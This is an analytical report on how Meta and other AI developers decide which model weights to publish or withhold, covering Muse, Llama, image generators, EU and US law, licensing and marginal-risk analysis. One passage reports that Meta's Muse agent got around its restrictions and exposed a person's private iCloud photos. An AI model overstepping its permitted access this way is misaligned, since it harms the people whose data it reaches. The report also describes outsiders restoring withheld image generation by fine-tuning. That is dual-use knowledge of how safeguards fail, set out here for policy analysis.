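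Even a permanent watermark would help with only some harms. It could help a social network label a fake photograph of a candidate. It would do much less against a fake intimate picture, which humiliates the victim even if everyone knows it is fake. It also would not identify who made the picture, since everyone who downloads the same decoder gets the same mark.

### What could justify opening a model

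Tse and colleagues recommend full publication of a model only when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for altered copies as well, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. A developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish without safeguards therefore can't justify publishing it by adding filters or refusals.

A model's lack of dangerous knowledge could justify releasing its weights, and the case is strongest for biological weapons. The developer would need to test the model it intends to release, both after a determined effort to restore that knowledge through fine-tuning and with relevant documents supplied in the prompt. Results from small experimental models are not enough to show that the release is safe. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters, while Meta's Behemoth was to have about 2 trillion.

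For hacking, protections outside the model are more promising than safeguards within it. A developer can give defenders early access to the model and delay releasing the weights while they use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. Thinking Machines makes this argument for staged release, noting that a model whose weights are too risky to release today may become less risky as defences improve.

Such a delay would not protect people from fake intimate pictures, because there is no security hole to fix. When Zuckerberg singled out image generation in 2024, he did not give a technical reason. A good one is that developers have not found a safeguard against these pictures that lasts once the weights are public, other than leaving image generation out.

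## Which multimodal models, or parts of them, have been withheld?

Meta has repeatedly released the weights of models that take images as input and respond in text, but it has withheld the weights of its main image, video and voice generators. Since April 2026 it has also withheld the weights of its strongest text-producing models, at least until it had better ones.

A developer could decide what to withhold based on a model's input modality, its output modality, or how close the model is to the most capable AI of the time. Input modality is a poor explanation of Meta's choices. Output modality explains most of its choices up to 2025, and how close a model was to Meta's own most capable AI explains those of 2026.

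### From Voicebox to Llama 4

| Date | Model | Inputs | Outputs | Published | Withheld | Reason Meta gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Voicebox | Text, speech | Speech | Paper, audio samples | Weights and code | Risk of misuse |
| June 2024 | Chameleon | Text, images | Text, images | Weights, with text output only | Image generation | Remaining risks |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Text | Text | Weights of all three sizes | Experimental parts for images, video and speech | Still in development |
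| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 vision models | Text, images | Text | Weights of two sizes | The largest image-reading version | None at launch |
| October 2024 | Movie Gen | Text, images, video | Video, sound | Paper, sample videos | Weights | Too slow and expensive for a product |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Text, images | Text, code | Weights | Nothing | Not applicable |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Text, images | Text | Test scores | Weights | Still in training |

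Meta had already withheld Voicebox, a speech model that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, when Zuckerberg told The Verge that the company might not open every modality. It had announced the model ten months earlier.

Two months after the interview, Meta withheld image generation in much the same way. Its Chameleon model can read and generate images, but Meta published it with text output only. Outsiders soon restored image generation by fine-tuning the published weights. This was possible because the language model itself had learned to compose the images.

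Meta released only part of Llama 3. In July 2024 it published its best language model at the time, with 405 billion parameters, but kept back the add-on parts for images, video and speech described in its paper on the model. Llama 3.2 added image input two months later, but only in two smaller sizes. People who wanted the 405-billion-parameter model to process images had to build that part themselves.

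Movie Gen makes video with sound from a written description, and can use a photograph to put a real person into a video. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, said it was still too slow and expensive to release as a product. That explains why Meta did not put it in an app, but not why it withheld the weights, since researchers can tolerate a slow model. Meta's spokespeople told Reuters that the company considers the risks of each model individually, but declined to give its assessment of Movie Gen.

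Behemoth is the weakest example of caution here. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release, so it is poor evidence of how Meta treats a dangerous model.

### The Muse models

| Date (2026) | Model | Inputs | Outputs | Published | Withheld | Reason Meta gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Text, images, speech | Text | No weights; hosted | Weights | Elevated risks, especially biological |
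| August | Muse Glimmer | Text, images | Text | Weights | Nothing | Not applicable |
| By September | Muse Image | Text, images | Images | No weights; hosted | Weights | Launched as a hosted product |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Text, images, video, documents | Text | No weights; hosted | Weights, and at first the strongest reasoning mode | Safety tests (for the reasoning mode) |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Text, apparently images | Text, code | No weights; hosted | Weights | Security and performance |
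| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Text, images, audio, video | Text | Weights | The later training that produced version 1.3 | Not applicable |

Sources differ slightly on which inputs Muse Spark accepts. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) lists voice, text and images for the April version. A table on Meta's developer page, *Models*, lists text, images, video and PDF files for versions 1.1 and 1.2, and the paragraph below it adds audio. Both sources list text as the only output.

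Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. According to telecomlive.in, he told Bloomberg that the model had raised concerns in some high-risk areas early in its training, "particularly around bio risk". That matches the high risk rating before safeguards in Meta's safety report. But Axios reported on launch day that Meta planned to publish a version under an open-source licence.

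Muse Spark was the best model Meta had, though not the best in the industry. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, ranks it fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and notes weaknesses in coding and agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps with tools.

#### Reading and drawing in separate models

Meta has not published the weights of its current image generator, Muse Image. It launched the model alongside a preview of Muse Video, which makes video with sound. They were the first image and video generators from Wang's unit. Muse Image can edit pictures and combine several reference images, and it works with Muse Spark. Meta later began selling access to Muse Image through its API.

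Meta's assistant uses two models, one that reads pictures and one that draws them, though it may look like one system to users. In October, Meta published a version of only one of them. This is close to what Zuckerberg suggested in 2024, and it separates the two abilities more cleanly than Chameleon did.

Muse Spark Open produces only text, but that text can be commands to other software. In one of Meta's demonstrations, the model operated the video editor DaVinci Resolve, looked through footage frame by frame, picked out the best shots and cropped them. Withholding Muse Image keeps Meta's own image generator out of such a setup, but users could presumably connect another developer's open one.

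#### What Meta opened in August

Muse Glimmer would be an important exception if it could generate images, but its model card lists text as the only output. *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026), the Oman Observer's reprint of a New York Times article, wrongly reports that Glimmer can generate images and is nearly identical to Muse Spark. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, while the version of Muse Spark that Meta opened in October has 816 billion.

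Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta trained Glimmer, a separate model, on Muse Spark's outputs and that Glimmer can run on a single graphics chip. This training method, called distillation, let Meta pass on some of Muse Spark's abilities while keeping the larger model's weights private.

Meta included the model's image encoder in the release. The model card, which arpecious reproduces in *Optime 30B*, describes a "dedicated perception encoder", and Hugging Face gives instructions for asking the model about an image. Meta could have left the encoder out and published a text-only model with little extra work, so it evidently did not see image input as a reason to withhold anything from a model of this size.

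The Times article also said that Muse Spark would remain closed. According to Constellation Research, Wang had said that version 1.2 would have open weights, and two months later it did.

#### The delay of Muse

In September, Zuckerberg cited the delay of Muse as evidence of Meta's care. Muse is an app, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and sell a car on someone's behalf. Paul reported for Reuters that Meta had postponed it in April to make it more secure, then launched it in the United States on 8 September. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, said the extra work had let the company "hit the minimum bar" for releasing it to the public.

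Some problems remained. An employee had asked the agent to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. This kind of danger comes from connecting an agent to people's accounts, so it is a good reason to delay an app but has little to do with whether outsiders may download the model that runs it.

The week before, when Axios asked Wang about stopping work for safety reasons, he said, "We have not yet had to pause" (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). The distinction also makes sense of this statement, since Meta had delayed a product without pausing the development of its models. Meta was also holding back the strongest reasoning mode of Muse Spark 1.3 for more safety tests, which it later made available.

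#### Three days in October

Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October and published Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta describes Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, as its most capable models, with larger base models than Muse Spark 1.3. (A base model is what a developer has after the long first stage of training, before it teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.)

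Wang said that week that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology but wants to keep offering good open alternatives, according to Kitson, who cites Bloomberg. This rule is much plainer than Zuckerberg's 2024 conditions. It includes nothing about images or video, and it does not require anyone to find a "qualitative change" in capability. Outsiders can check it fairly easily because they only need to know whether Meta has a better model, though the word "generally" allows exceptions in both directions.

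Muse Spark Open fits the rule because it was two steps behind. Meta built it from version 1.2, which it had released in August. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* compares that version with its successor and with two rivals:

| Test | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long coding tasks) | 55.0 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer, with partial credit) | 47.6 | 66.9 | 62.7 | 68.3 |
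| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding by typed commands) | 82.9 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| JobBench (professional tools) | 61.6 | 64.9 | 45.4 | 65.7 |

Meta's open model was well behind the closed one on long coding tasks and computer use, but only slightly behind on professional tools. Some of the difference may be because Meta ran version 1.3 at a higher level of reasoning.

The open version also differs a little from the hosted version 1.2. According to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, it scored about the same on JobBench (61.8) but lower on Terminal-Bench (76.4). The extra safety training could have reduced its coding ability, or Meta may have tested it under different conditions. Riley also notes that three Chinese open-weight models scored higher on Terminal-Bench, with Kimi K3 at 85, so the release did not give the public an unmatched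 coding ability.

Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, according to PyTorch, so Meta released more than these scores indicate. Meta withheld the later training, which accounts for the improvement from one version to the next. Outsiders can't directly copy that training, but they can start from the same base model and try to make similar improvements. A developer that judges an open release only by the finished model's scores would underestimate what skilled users can do with it.

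Users may not get every type of input that Meta lists. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a converted copy for people who want to run the model themselves, is labeled for image and text input only. Whether a downloader can use audio and video depends partly on the software that runs the weights.

### Three possible rules

The next table compares Meta's decisions with three rules. Under the input rule, Meta withholds anything that takes in more than text. Under the output rule, it withholds anything that generates images, video or speech. Under the frontier rule, it withholds its best model of each kind at the time. "Yes" means the rule predicts what Meta did. The table leaves out Behemoth because poor performance could explain that decision on its own.

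| Model | Decision | Input rule | Output rule | Frontier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox | Withheld | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chameleon's text output | Opened | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chameleon's image output | Withheld | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 | Opened | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.2 vision models | Opened | No | Yes | Yes |
| Movie Gen | Withheld | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Opened | No | Yes | Unclear |
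| Muse Spark | Withheld | Yes | No | Yes |
| Muse Image | Withheld | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | Opened | No | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Withheld | Yes | No | Yes |
| Muse Wonder | Withheld | Yes | No | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open | Opened | No | Yes | Yes |

(Llama 4 is unclear because Maverick was the best model Meta had finished, but Behemoth was on the way.)

#### Inputs

The input rule is right in eight of 13 cases, but this score overstates how useful the rule is. Almost every model in the table takes in more than text, so applying the rule is mostly the same as guessing that Meta will withhold everything. The rule is wrong about every multimodal model whose weights Meta released.

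Muse Spark 1.2 is the best single piece of evidence against it. Meta offered that model only as a hosted service in August and published its weights in October, and in between it did not take away the ability to read images or video. Something other than the inputs must have changed. (Image input did affect which countries could use some Llama models, for legal reasons.)

#### Outputs

Before 2026, every decision fit the output rule, and producing only text was enough for Meta to open a model. From 2026, the rule fails for Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, which are closed although they write text.

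Meta doesn't withhold every model that generates sound. In August 2023, two months after it withheld Voicebox, it published the weights of MusicGen and AudioGen, which make music and sound effects from a description.

Meta's decisions fit a narrower version of the rule better: it may be withholding generators whose output could pass for a recording of a real person, which are also the ones that do the most harm when open. Voicebox can copy a person's voice, Movie Gen can put a person into a video, and Muse Image can alter someone's photograph, whereas MusicGen is not much use for impersonating anybody. Chameleon fits less well, because Meta did not build it to depict particular people, though users could probably have trained it to.

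#### The frontier

Meta's decisions in 2026 all fit the frontier rule, but its release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 did not. Llama 3.1 was Meta's strongest language model at the time, and Meta published all of it. Wang's statement therefore describes a newer policy, which is consistent with the more cautious tone of Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025.

Meta seems to define the frontier by its own models, since Muse Spark ranked only fourth in the industry when Meta withheld it. A purely commercial rule would lead to much the same decisions, because a company usually most wants to sell its best model.

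Capability and danger tend to increase together, so the frontier rule could also be a safety rule. Wang's remark about biological risk supports this reading. But if Meta had a fixed limit on how dangerous an open model could be, version 1.2, which was somewhat stronger than the original Muse Spark, should have been harder to open. Meta opened it six months after the original came out. The open version's extra safety training could explain this. Or Meta may be judging marginal risk, which falls as competitors publish stronger models.

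#### Telling the rules apart

Muse Image fits both the output rule and the frontier rule, because it is a generator and the best one Meta has. Older generators make it easier to tell the two rules apart. Meta has not published Movie Gen, which is two years old, although a pure frontier rule would have allowed it by now. Chameleon's image output was never the best Meta had, since the company's products already used a different generator called Emu, but Meta still withheld it.

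This suggests that Meta keeps generators of realistic images, video and voices private whatever their quality, but keeps text-producing models private only while they are its best. The evidence for the claim about generators is weak. Movie Gen may have stayed private because publishing an old research model takes work and brings Meta little benefit.

Meta's future decisions could show which rule it follows. Muse Wonder has already overtaken Muse Spark 1.3, so under the frontier rule Meta should be willing to release the weights of version 1.3. At some point Meta will also replace Muse Image with a better generator. If it then releases the old generator's weights, quality was the main consideration. If it keeps releasing the weights of outdated text models but never those of an outdated image generator, it is probably following the output rule.

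### Other developers

OpenAI's releases look much like Meta's. It published the weights of Whisper, which turns speech into text, in 2022 and those of its gpt-oss models, which handle only text, in August 2025. It has kept its recent image and video generators on its own servers. OpenAI's releases also fit the frontier rule, because gpt-oss was weaker than the models the company was selling.

OpenAI also published only part of DALL·E in 2021. It released the encoder and decoder that convert between pixels and image tokens, but withheld the network that composes a picture from a description, which was the hardest part to replace. Later that year it published a small version of another generator, GLIDE, trained on data from which pictures of people had been removed. A developer worried about fake pictures of real people can therefore release a model trained on filtered data instead of withholding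 the generator entirely, though users can fine-tune the model to generate people.

Google has published Gemma models that read images and answer in text, but keeps its Imagen and Veo generators private. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed.

Developers of open image and video generators don't decide which weights to withhold by type of output, but some withhold their best models. Tencent released the weights of its video generator, HunyuanVideo, in December 2024. When Black Forest Labs introduced Flux in August 2024, it published the weights of two versions and offered the strongest, Flux Pro, only through an API. Alibaba published the weights of its Wan 2.1 and 2.2 video generators in 2025, then launched Wan 2.5 that September as a hosted service.

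Some of the newest models are hard to access even in hosted form. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, although it had taken first place on Artificial Analysis' index in October 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI announced that it would limit the most powerful hacking abilities of its Astra model to a smaller group of testers. OpenAI was restricting a subject, hacking, rather than a modality, and it could do so because the model stayed on its servers.

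Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" that some companies were "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Customers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, so that criticism does not apply to it, but unlike with Llama, they do not get the weights.

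## How far do law and money explain the decisions?

Meta may keep its best text models private out of caution, but a company that sells AI would do much the same for profit. Legal trouble can also make a company withhold a model it considers safe. The clearest example is in Europe, where Meta withheld models because of their modalities, without claiming they were dangerous.

### The European exclusion

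In July 2024 Meta said it would release a multimodal Llama model within months, but not in the European Union, and blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the dispute was over privacy law. Meta had announced in May that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications about opting out. In June regulators told it to pause, and sent it dozens of questions a couple of weeks later.

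Britain has nearly the same privacy law as the EU, but Meta planned to launch the model there because it did not see the same uncertainty. It also kept offering text-only Llama models in the EU. Written posts can be personal data too, so privacy law alone does not explain why Meta treated the multimodal model differently. Perhaps it expected photographs of people's faces to raise harder questions.

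The exclusion took effect with Llama 3.2 that September. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants "worldwide" rights, but the *USE POLICY* it incorporates withholds rights to the multimodal models from people who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta also blocked EU downloads on Hugging Face, as Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licences, records the same exclusion for Llama 4.

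The restriction was still in force in August 2026. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an American company may have its Paris staff build a product on a multimodal Llama model and may sell that product to French customers, but a French company may not build the same product. An EU resident who works directly for a foreign company may use the model at work but not for a hobby.

Withholding the weights in Europe would not make sense as a safety measure, since they are available almost everywhere else and Europeans can use finished products that contain them.

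The dispute over Facebook and Instagram posts may not be the only reason for Meta's restriction. In May 2025 the Irish privacy regulator let the training go ahead and a court in Cologne refused to stop it, but Meta kept the restriction. Meta may not have bothered to revise the terms of ageing models. It may also have had other European laws in mind. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainty.

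Meta now seems less worried about releasing these models in Europe. According to the hosting company Baseten, it published Muse Glimmer, which takes images as input, under Apache 2.0. This standard software licence excludes no country. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main restrictions in Muse Spark Open's licence, and a European exclusion is not among them.

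### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives developers a modest reason to publish small models and very little reason to publish large ones. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model carries "systemic risk", which roughly means it could do serious harm across the EU. A frontier release is likely to fall into that category, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

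The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per training token. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold, although it handled only text. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, according to Meta, so it would cross the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. Llama 4 Scout trained on about that many, so Muse Spark Open could well exceed the threshold.

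The European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold still carries systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the number of users, and the model's input and output modalities. Image generation could therefore contribute to such a decision, but it does not determine the outcome by itself.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission gave more weight to what a model generates than to what it takes as input. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Leaving out the image generator would not exempt a large language model from these rules, because the model would still generate text.

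The guidelines also specify that a licence is not free and open if it restricts companies above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. Meta's Llama licences would therefore fail because of their limit of 700 million users. Muse Spark Open's licence would probably fail too, while Glimmer's would probably pass.

A model as strong as Muse Wonder very likely exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold, in which case Meta would owe the same documents whether it published or withheld the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, therefore probably overstated the effect of Meta's choice in writing that it "decides what it owes under the EU AI Act".

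Another part of the Act could discourage the release of image generators. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect, and open-source systems are not exempt. Nobody can guarantee that output will be marked once people run the weights themselves. But the duty falls on whoever provides the finished system, so it may not apply to a developer that publishes only weights.

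### Rules in the United States

American policy has mostly left developers free to publish weights. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring the risks of open weights instead of restricting their release. An export rule from January 2025 covered the weights of the most heavily trained closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. The administration's AI Action Plan, issued in July 2025, encouraged open-weight models.

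California came closer to a restriction in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of very large models take steps to prevent catastrophic misuse. Critics said a developer could hardly guarantee this once others could alter the model. The governor vetoed the bill. A 2025 law, SB 53, instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a report that includes the output modalities it supports. It does not forbid releasing the weights. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

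In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) responded that his company, Anthropic, had never advocated banning open weights, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". Such a ban would restrict which models American companies could use, but it would not restrict American developers who want to publish their own weights.

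The Trump administration also planned a voluntary 30-day review of models, according to 凤凰网's *6500字“檄文”杀入AI圈，万亿科技巨头要改游戏规则* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the Financial Times. Zuckerberg objected that 30 days was too long. In the Meta essay, he proposed that developers share unfinished versions with the government during training, so that officials could find and fix security holes without delaying a release. This would work reasonably well for that purpose, but it would be a poor substitute for reviewing open weights, because later training can change what a model can do and what it refuses.

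For image generators, the most relevant federal law is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish fake intimate images of real people without their consent, and it requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law is aimed at people who post the images and platforms that carry them, not directly at developers that only publish weights. But Meta also owns Facebook and Instagram, so if it published an image generator, it would have to remove the illegal images that people made with the generator and posted there.

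### What Meta sells

In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued in an open letter that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta, unlike closed developers, was not in the business of selling access to models. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reports that he also repeated a point he had made to Patel, that opening one model gives away no great advantage.

Meta now sells access to models. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company might keep its next model, codenamed Avocado, closed and charge for it. That model became Muse Spark, according to Quartz. By October 2026 developers were paying to use Muse Wonder, and Meta planned to put it in the paid tier of its Muse agent.

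Meta's spending has also put pressure on it to show a return. In July 2026 it disclosed that investment in AI infrastructure had cut its free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) by 91%. Its shares fell by nearly 8%, 凤凰网 reported. They rose by as much as 4.7% when Meta launched Muse Wonder, according to Constantin, though other factors may have contributed.

Fees from developers are unlikely to pay for much of this soon. Meta took $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter, according to PPC Land, and it charges developers relatively little. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says only one comparably intelligent model cost less to run than Muse Spark 1.1. Zuckerberg complained that other developers had "very high margins", and the article notes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising. Meta's low prices and advertising income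 make it less likely that it withholds weights mainly to protect fees from developers. But Meta could be keeping prices low to win customers from rivals before raising prices later.

Meta also collects data by hosting a model. According to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, developers who let Meta train on their inputs and outputs get a steep discount on Muse Spark 1.2, with the same weights as the full-price version. They pay 10 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens. Meta cannot see the inputs or outputs of people who run Llama themselves. A company that wants to learn from its users therefore has a reason to host a model even if it earns little from each request.

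Zuckerberg also seems to value a lead over competitors more than he did in 2024. He wrote in the 2026 essay that other developers copy innovations within months, and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 about two months after launching it. The two periods may match by coincidence, since the extra safety training also took time.

### Distillation

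Developers may also withhold weights to make it harder for rivals to copy their models. A rival that has the weights can distill the model more easily. It can generate as much training data as its hardware allows, and the model's owner can't cut it off by closing an account. It can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which provides more information than the text alone.

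Keeping a model on the developer's own servers does not prevent distillation. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, but Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Anthropic accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Closed access still makes copying slower and easier to detect, which could be worth a lot if a two-month lead is valuable.

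Zuckerberg does not offer this as a reason for withholding Meta's models. When the Trump administration promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models, he defended "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta benefits from that principle. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was training Avocado partly on the outputs of open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba.

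Meta has changed its rules on using its models' outputs to train other models. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using outputs to train another company's model. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama". The licence for Muse Spark Open, published two months after Zuckerberg's essay, may be more restrictive again. Lambert says its restrictions also apply to the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train on them.

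### What the licences charge for

Publishing weights does not have to mean giving up all the revenue from them, because a licence can require some companies to pay.

| | Llama 3.2 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 | Meta's own |
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Nobody | Companies with revenue above $20 million a month |
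| Required label on products | "Built with Llama" | None | "Built with Muse" |
| Training other models on its outputs | Allowed, with "Llama" in the name | No limit in the licence | Unclear |

The Llama limit affects only the handful of companies that already had more than 700 million users when Meta released the model. A company that grows past that number later does not need Meta's permission. The Muse Spark Open limit is much easier to reach. It is $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, which many ordinary companies earn, and Lambert says it counts revenue from the whole business, not just from products that use the model.

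Lambert explains that other developers of open models have set similar limits to get a share of the money when hosting companies resell access. He expects that many users will ignore Meta's terms and that Meta will pursue only flagrant violations. The licence does allow companies to use the model for internal research and applications.

Meta released the small model under its most permissive licence and the large model under a stricter one. Hosting companies could more easily sell the large model in competition with Meta. Safety does not explain the difference very well, because a revenue limit does not stop criminals, who are unlikely to earn $20 million a month or to request a licence.

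### What would tell the motives apart?

| If Meta withholds because of | It should | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Keep a dangerous model private however old it is, unless better safeguards or rivals' releases lower the added risk | It opened Muse Spark 1.2 after extra safety training |
| Law | Restrict a model where the law is a problem and lift the restriction when the problem ends | It excluded EU developers from multimodal Llama models but kept the exclusion after the privacy dispute eased |
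| Money | Keep a model private while customers will pay extra for it, then open it | It opened Muse Spark 1.2 six weeks after releasing version 1.3 |

The October release fits the commercial explanation well, but Meta had decided on it before version 1.3. In August, when 1.2 was its best model, it announced that it would publish the weights. A company concerned only with revenue might have kept quiet, since customers could put off paying for a model that would soon be free to download. The promise also makes it less likely that safety tests decided the matter in October. Either Meta had done most of the testing by August, or it didn't expect the results to change its plans.

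Movie Gen is harder to explain by revenue alone, because Meta still keeps its weights private even though it now has newer video technology to sell. Meta may be concerned about fake videos. It may also be concerned about copyright, because anyone who has a generator's weights can test it as much as they like to see whether it reproduces the films and photographs it was trained on, and use the results in court.

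Meta has both a commercial and a security motive for withholding the weights of Muse Wonder, because it is the model that customers have most reason to pay for and probably also the most useful to an attacker. Both of the reasons that Kitson attributes to Wang are therefore plausible, but nobody outside Meta can tell whether either would have been enough on its own.

Meta could answer much of that question by publishing the risk rating that Muse Wonder would receive as an open-weight model. A high rating would mean that Meta's safety rules required it to withhold the weights, regardless of their commercial value. Under a rating of "moderate or lower", the rules would have allowed release, and Meta would need to give another reason for withholding the weights.

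## Does withholding help when others release comparable models?

If Meta kept a model's weights private and another company published an equally capable model a week later, Meta's caution would protect hardly anyone. The benefit of withholding depends on how much the model adds to what people can already download and how soon somebody else publishes a similar one.

### Estimating the added risk

OpenAI reasoned about marginal risk when it released the largest GPT-2, and Meta did so for Muse Glimmer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a six-step method based on threat modelling in computer security. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to identify the risk that exists without open models and the defences that already limit it.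 The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk. The last two steps are to estimate how easily people could build new defences and to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had not completed all the steps. They concluded that those six studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong.

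The table applies the method to two models a developer might consider releasing openly: a generator that turns a photograph into a video, and a language model that helps with laboratory biology.

| Step | Video generator | Biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone makes a sexual video of a classmate or former partner | A small group with little training tries to produce a known pathogen |
| Existing risk | Photo editors, face-swapping tools and older open generators | Textbooks, papers, web searches and existing open models |
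| Existing defences | Platforms remove videos that victims report; the law punishes people who post them | Laboratory work is hard; governments control some materials |
| Evidence of added risk | Compare how convincing the old and new fakes are, and how much skill they take | Compare beginners who use the new model with beginners who use the best existing open one |
| New defences | Sharing sites can remove versions adapted to one person, but private copies remain | Tighter control of materials, faster vaccines |
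| Uncertainty | Researchers cannot count the fakes that people share privately | Attacks are too rare to count |

Kapoor and colleagues examined a case close to the video generator, sexual images made without consent, and found considerable added risk. People had made such images with photo editors for years, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 images of women, but open generators let people with no skill depict a person of their choice. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop these generators from spreading, since many ran on a laptop or phone, but they considered a crackdown on versions adapted for abuse feasible and warranted.

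That finding compares open generators as a group with older tools. Releasing one more generator adds only the ability to do well what the existing open ones do badly, which might be making a long video with speech from one photograph.

The evidence that language models could help with biological attacks was weaker in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies that found language models gave would-be attackers little more information than the internet did, and they suggested that information might not be the main obstacle. Models have improved a great deal since then. By April 2026, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, before safeguards were added, would help somebody build a weapon.

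The answer also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* reproduces Zuckerberg's 2024 view that the starting point should be whether a model enables more harm than information people can quickly find through Google. That standard is now hard to meet, because a model that can explain why an experiment failed does far more than a search engine. Meta used an easier standard when it compared Muse Glimmer with Kimi K3.

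If every developer compares its model with the best open one, five developers in turn can each release a slightly better model and truthfully say that it added little, yet the public still ends up with much more dangerous models. A company can use this comparison to judge whether its own restraint would help, but it is the wrong comparison for deciding whether all the companies should hold back together.

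### The American government's position

NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that recommended monitoring open weights, also relied on marginal risk (NTIA, 2024). It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but kept open the option of restricting some future models. It acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arise only after models with the dangerous abilities existed.

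This is less of a problem because closed models usually acquire a dangerous ability first. Tests on them can give the government some months' warning of what open models will be able to do.

NTIA wrote its report under an order from President Biden that President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that Mondaq describes as a voluntary framework for giving the government access to certain advanced models before release. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, according to a clause quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

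In July, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had not ruled out action against open models over concerns about China. In August, officials told AI companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, which it exempted, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Mozilla wrote that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

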